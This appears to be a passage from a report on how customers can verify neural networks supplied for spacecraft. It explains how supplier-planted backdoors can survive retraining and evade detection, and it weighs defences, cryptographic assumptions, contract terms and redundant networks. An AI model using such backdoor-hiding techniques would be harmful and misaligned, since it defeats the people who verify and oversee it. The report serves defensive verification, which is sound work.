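Training the delivered network further may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that a supplier can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and never changes under ordinary training. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it affects the result. If a network stored each weight three times and used the median, changing one copy would have no effect, so training would leave all three unchanged. The actual construction uses error correction to similar effect. A verifier with access to the weights would at least notice that training had not changed them, which would be suspicious in itself.

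Another approach is to run the network several times on each input, adding different random noise each time, and average the answers. This works if the trigger is much smaller than the noise. But a supplier who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the network inaccurate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. Suppose a network's output f(x) should be three times its input, and is, except on a few inputs chosen by an attacker. To find the output for 7, the user picks a random number r and calculates f(7 + r) − f(r). The result should be 21, and neither 7 + r nor r is likely to be one of the attacker's inputs. If the network is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the difference is wrong at most about 2% of the time, and the median of many such differences, each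 with a new r, is almost always right.

This requires only queries, so it would work even with a locked file. But the proof covers only tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. An engineer who knew that a controller's correct commands were nearly linear would probably write the formula instead of using a network. Nobody has shown that recognising a satellite in an image has such a structure.

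It may be more practical to copy the network by training a new one only on the original's answers to the customer's own images. Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the signature backdoor changes the answer, so the copy should turn out the same as if the original had no backdoor. This argument fails if the supplier chooses any of the images, and it does not extend to the full-access construction.

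### Whether the assumptions still hold

AI models found weaknesses in several cryptographic schemes during 2026, but none of the published results undermines the theorem. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme. The attack hardly matters for the query-only result, because a supplier can use another scheme. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without publishing their methods. These weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The query-only result would fail only if one-way functions did not exist.

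On 30 November, Anthropic published a more direct challenge to the lattice assumption, a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption faster. The full-access backdoor relies on lattices without this structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to IT之家's *松口气* (2026), a group of 21 cryptographers reviewed the work and concluded that it contains no stronger quantum attack on them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the theorem, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

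In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a separate draft of a fast quantum algorithm that could also affect unstructured lattices. The claim is still unsettled, and *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) notes that several of its key proofs are only sketches. Even if it is correct, a verifier would need a large quantum computer to use the algorithm.

The planted clique assumption also stands. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reported that no efficient method is known for hidden groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points. October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove the assumption, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still be too hard for any efficient test.

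### Contract terms and what they cost

The customer should pay the verifier directly, and the fee should not depend on the findings, so that the verifier stays financially and managerially independent. If the customer is a prime contractor, it is better for the satellite's eventual owner to pay.

Computing time is often a small part of the cost of verification. On InnoCube's processor, 300,000 comparisons between the original and converted networks would take just over three hours. Real-time tests take longer, and 3,000 docking runs of 15 minutes each would occupy a test bench for a month. The largest expense is probably the specialists who design the tests and build the simulator.

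The contract should let the verifier, and any later replacement, use the weights, data and code for as long as the satellite operates. If the vendor refuses to hand over some of this material, it can place a copy in escrow with a neutral company, which releases it under agreed conditions such as the vendor's bankruptcy or an accident investigation. The verifier can use the escrowed material before launch only if the contract makes verification one of those conditions. Escrow usually involves a yearly fee and takes some of the vendor's time. Because the deposit may be incomplete, someone should rebuild the network from it before the customer accepts delivery.

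**Repeatable training and builds.** If the vendor records every version, setting and random seed, the verifier can repeat the training and compare the weights. The customer should choose the seeds after the vendor has frozen the code and data, because the full-access backdoors require control over the random numbers. Reinforcement learning sometimes fails with an unlucky seed, so the customer could supply a numbered list of 20 seeds and require the vendor to report the result for each. A billion steps like those in InnoCube's last round would take about 28 hours in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second.

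Repeating the training to get identical weights may require slower settings, because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order. If the weights differ, the verifier can compare only behaviour, and a backdoored network would pass that comparison. Repeating the training also reproduces any badly chosen reward or poisoned data. The verifier cannot repeat the training of a pretrained network whose maker has kept the training data private. The compiler must likewise always produce an identical flight file from the same network and settings.

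**A component inventory** lists every part with its version, checksum, supplier and licence. SPDX and CycloneDX, two open formats for software inventories, have fields for models and data sets. For the Moon tracker, the list would include the 40 images, ImageNet-21k and DINO. If someone later found a backdoor in DINO, operators could quickly identify which satellites use networks derived from it.

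The customer should also ask each company to add its assumptions, such as the range of masses or the number of working magnetic coils, to the inventory. An entry about the coils would have given someone a reason to tell InnoCube's trainers that the satellite would use only one set. Starting such a list takes little effort, but somebody has to keep it current.

The verifier should own an independent simulator and test set. After a failure, the verifier should tell the vendor what kind of image caused it but withhold the image itself, so that the vendor cannot train on the test. The simulator should use different physics code from the vendor's and separate measurements of the satellite. The simulator is expensive, but other missions can reuse much of it.

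A customer can require the network to run on at least two chips from different makers, using only operations that all their compilers support. The verifier can then compare the chips' outputs, and the customer can change supplier if one chip fails in a particle-beam test. This requires a second conversion of the network and a second set of hardware tests. If a compiler forces changes to the network, as with the lunar rover, the network may also lose some speed and accuracy.

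### The Aerospace Corporation and two JPL projects

The Aerospace Corporation is an example of an outside organisation that can work with developers. In comments to a US standards agency, it describes itself as a federally funded research and development centre with more than 60 years' experience of mission assurance (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). US rules bar such centres from bidding against companies for ordinary federal contracts, so it has less reason than a rival manufacturer to misuse a vendor's secrets.

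The Aerospace Corporation began its trusted AI framework in November 2019 by interviewing its own specialists and reviewing published work. By January 2020, it had grouped the results into "threads", or themes for understanding, testing and monitoring AI so that users can trust it. The framework contains definitions and good practices for each phase of development.

The corporation approached NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) to find out whether this general advice was useful for spacecraft. *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two organisations applied it to two JPL projects, MAARS and OWLS. MAARS is a set of programs meant to make a planetary rover safer and more productive. OWLS combines microscopes, a mass spectrometer and software to search for life on an icy moon. Its software must also choose which data to send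 to Earth, so an error could discard the observation the mission was looking for.

For *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, Amini, Ono and colleagues (2022) interviewed JPL staff responsible for autonomous systems about what they would need to trust one, then worked through the framework for each project. This led them to adapt the framework's threads to space exploration and add a way to estimate how much trust a mission needs, based on its criticality and its stakeholders.

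This was cooperation rather than independent verification. People from both organisations wrote the reports, and the stated aim was to encourage good practice and help missions adopt AI. The work did not include a decision on whether either system was fit to fly. Access was also easy because JPL had agreed to take part. A verifier facing a reluctant vendor could use the framework as a list of questions, but would need a contract requiring the vendor to answer them.

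### Two networks instead of one

A customer who cannot inspect a network might buy a second one from another vendor and stop the spacecraft's approach whenever the two disagree. As with two versions of a program, this works well only if the two networks' failures are largely independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as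 independence would predict. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 that this can happen even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. The probability that two such programs fail together is then the average of θ(x)², which is never less than the square of the average of θ(x). Suppose 1% of images contain glare, and each network has a 10% chance of failing on those and never fails on the rest. Each network fails on one image in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

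Separately developed neural networks can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from docking, but results on spacecraft images also give reason for concern. One version of SPNv3 and a network of a different design, HRFormer-S, both had large average errors in flight, although averages cannot show whether they failed on the same images.

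A check is more independent if it differs from the original component in more than its vendor. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that the more image networks' training methods differed, the less correlated their errors were. A second network trained on different images is therefore a better check than one with a different architecture trained on the same images. A rangefinder is probably better than either, because glare affects it differently from a camera.

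Diversity is more convincing as a defence against backdoors. Two suppliers who do not cooperate will have different keys, so a trigger for one network will normally leave the other unaffected, and the two will disagree. This protection disappears if both suppliers started from the same pretrained network, which is another reason to keep an inventory.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors have good reason to protect trade secrets, but withholding the weights protects less than they may think, because a vendor that delivers a working copy is already exposed to model extraction, in which someone reconstructs a model from its answers to many queries. Weber and Franke list this among the risks for space missions. The verifier can reduce any further risk by working at the vendor's site on a computer without an internet connection and taking away only the results. A vendor can fairly reject a verifier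 that sells competing products. If it rejects every verifier, the customer should treat the network as unverified and subtract the cost of a guard and extra sensors from the price.

Export control is harder to negotiate, because the law may prevent the vendor from sharing. Under US rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A European customer of an American vendor may therefore need a licence before its verifier can see the weights. The customer could instead hire an American verifier and receive only the conclusions, but it would then have to trust the report without seeing the evidence. A licence can take months, so the customer should ask about export control before choosing a vendor.

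For a small mission, the full list of contract terms could cost more than the satellite. Checksums, an inventory, seeds chosen by the customer, and the right to a working copy are nearly free. A secret test set and a simple guard should come next, since both are useful even if the vendor discloses nothing else. Several small missions that use the same processor could hire one verifier and share the cost of beam tests and a simulator, although a flaw in that simulator would then affect all of them.
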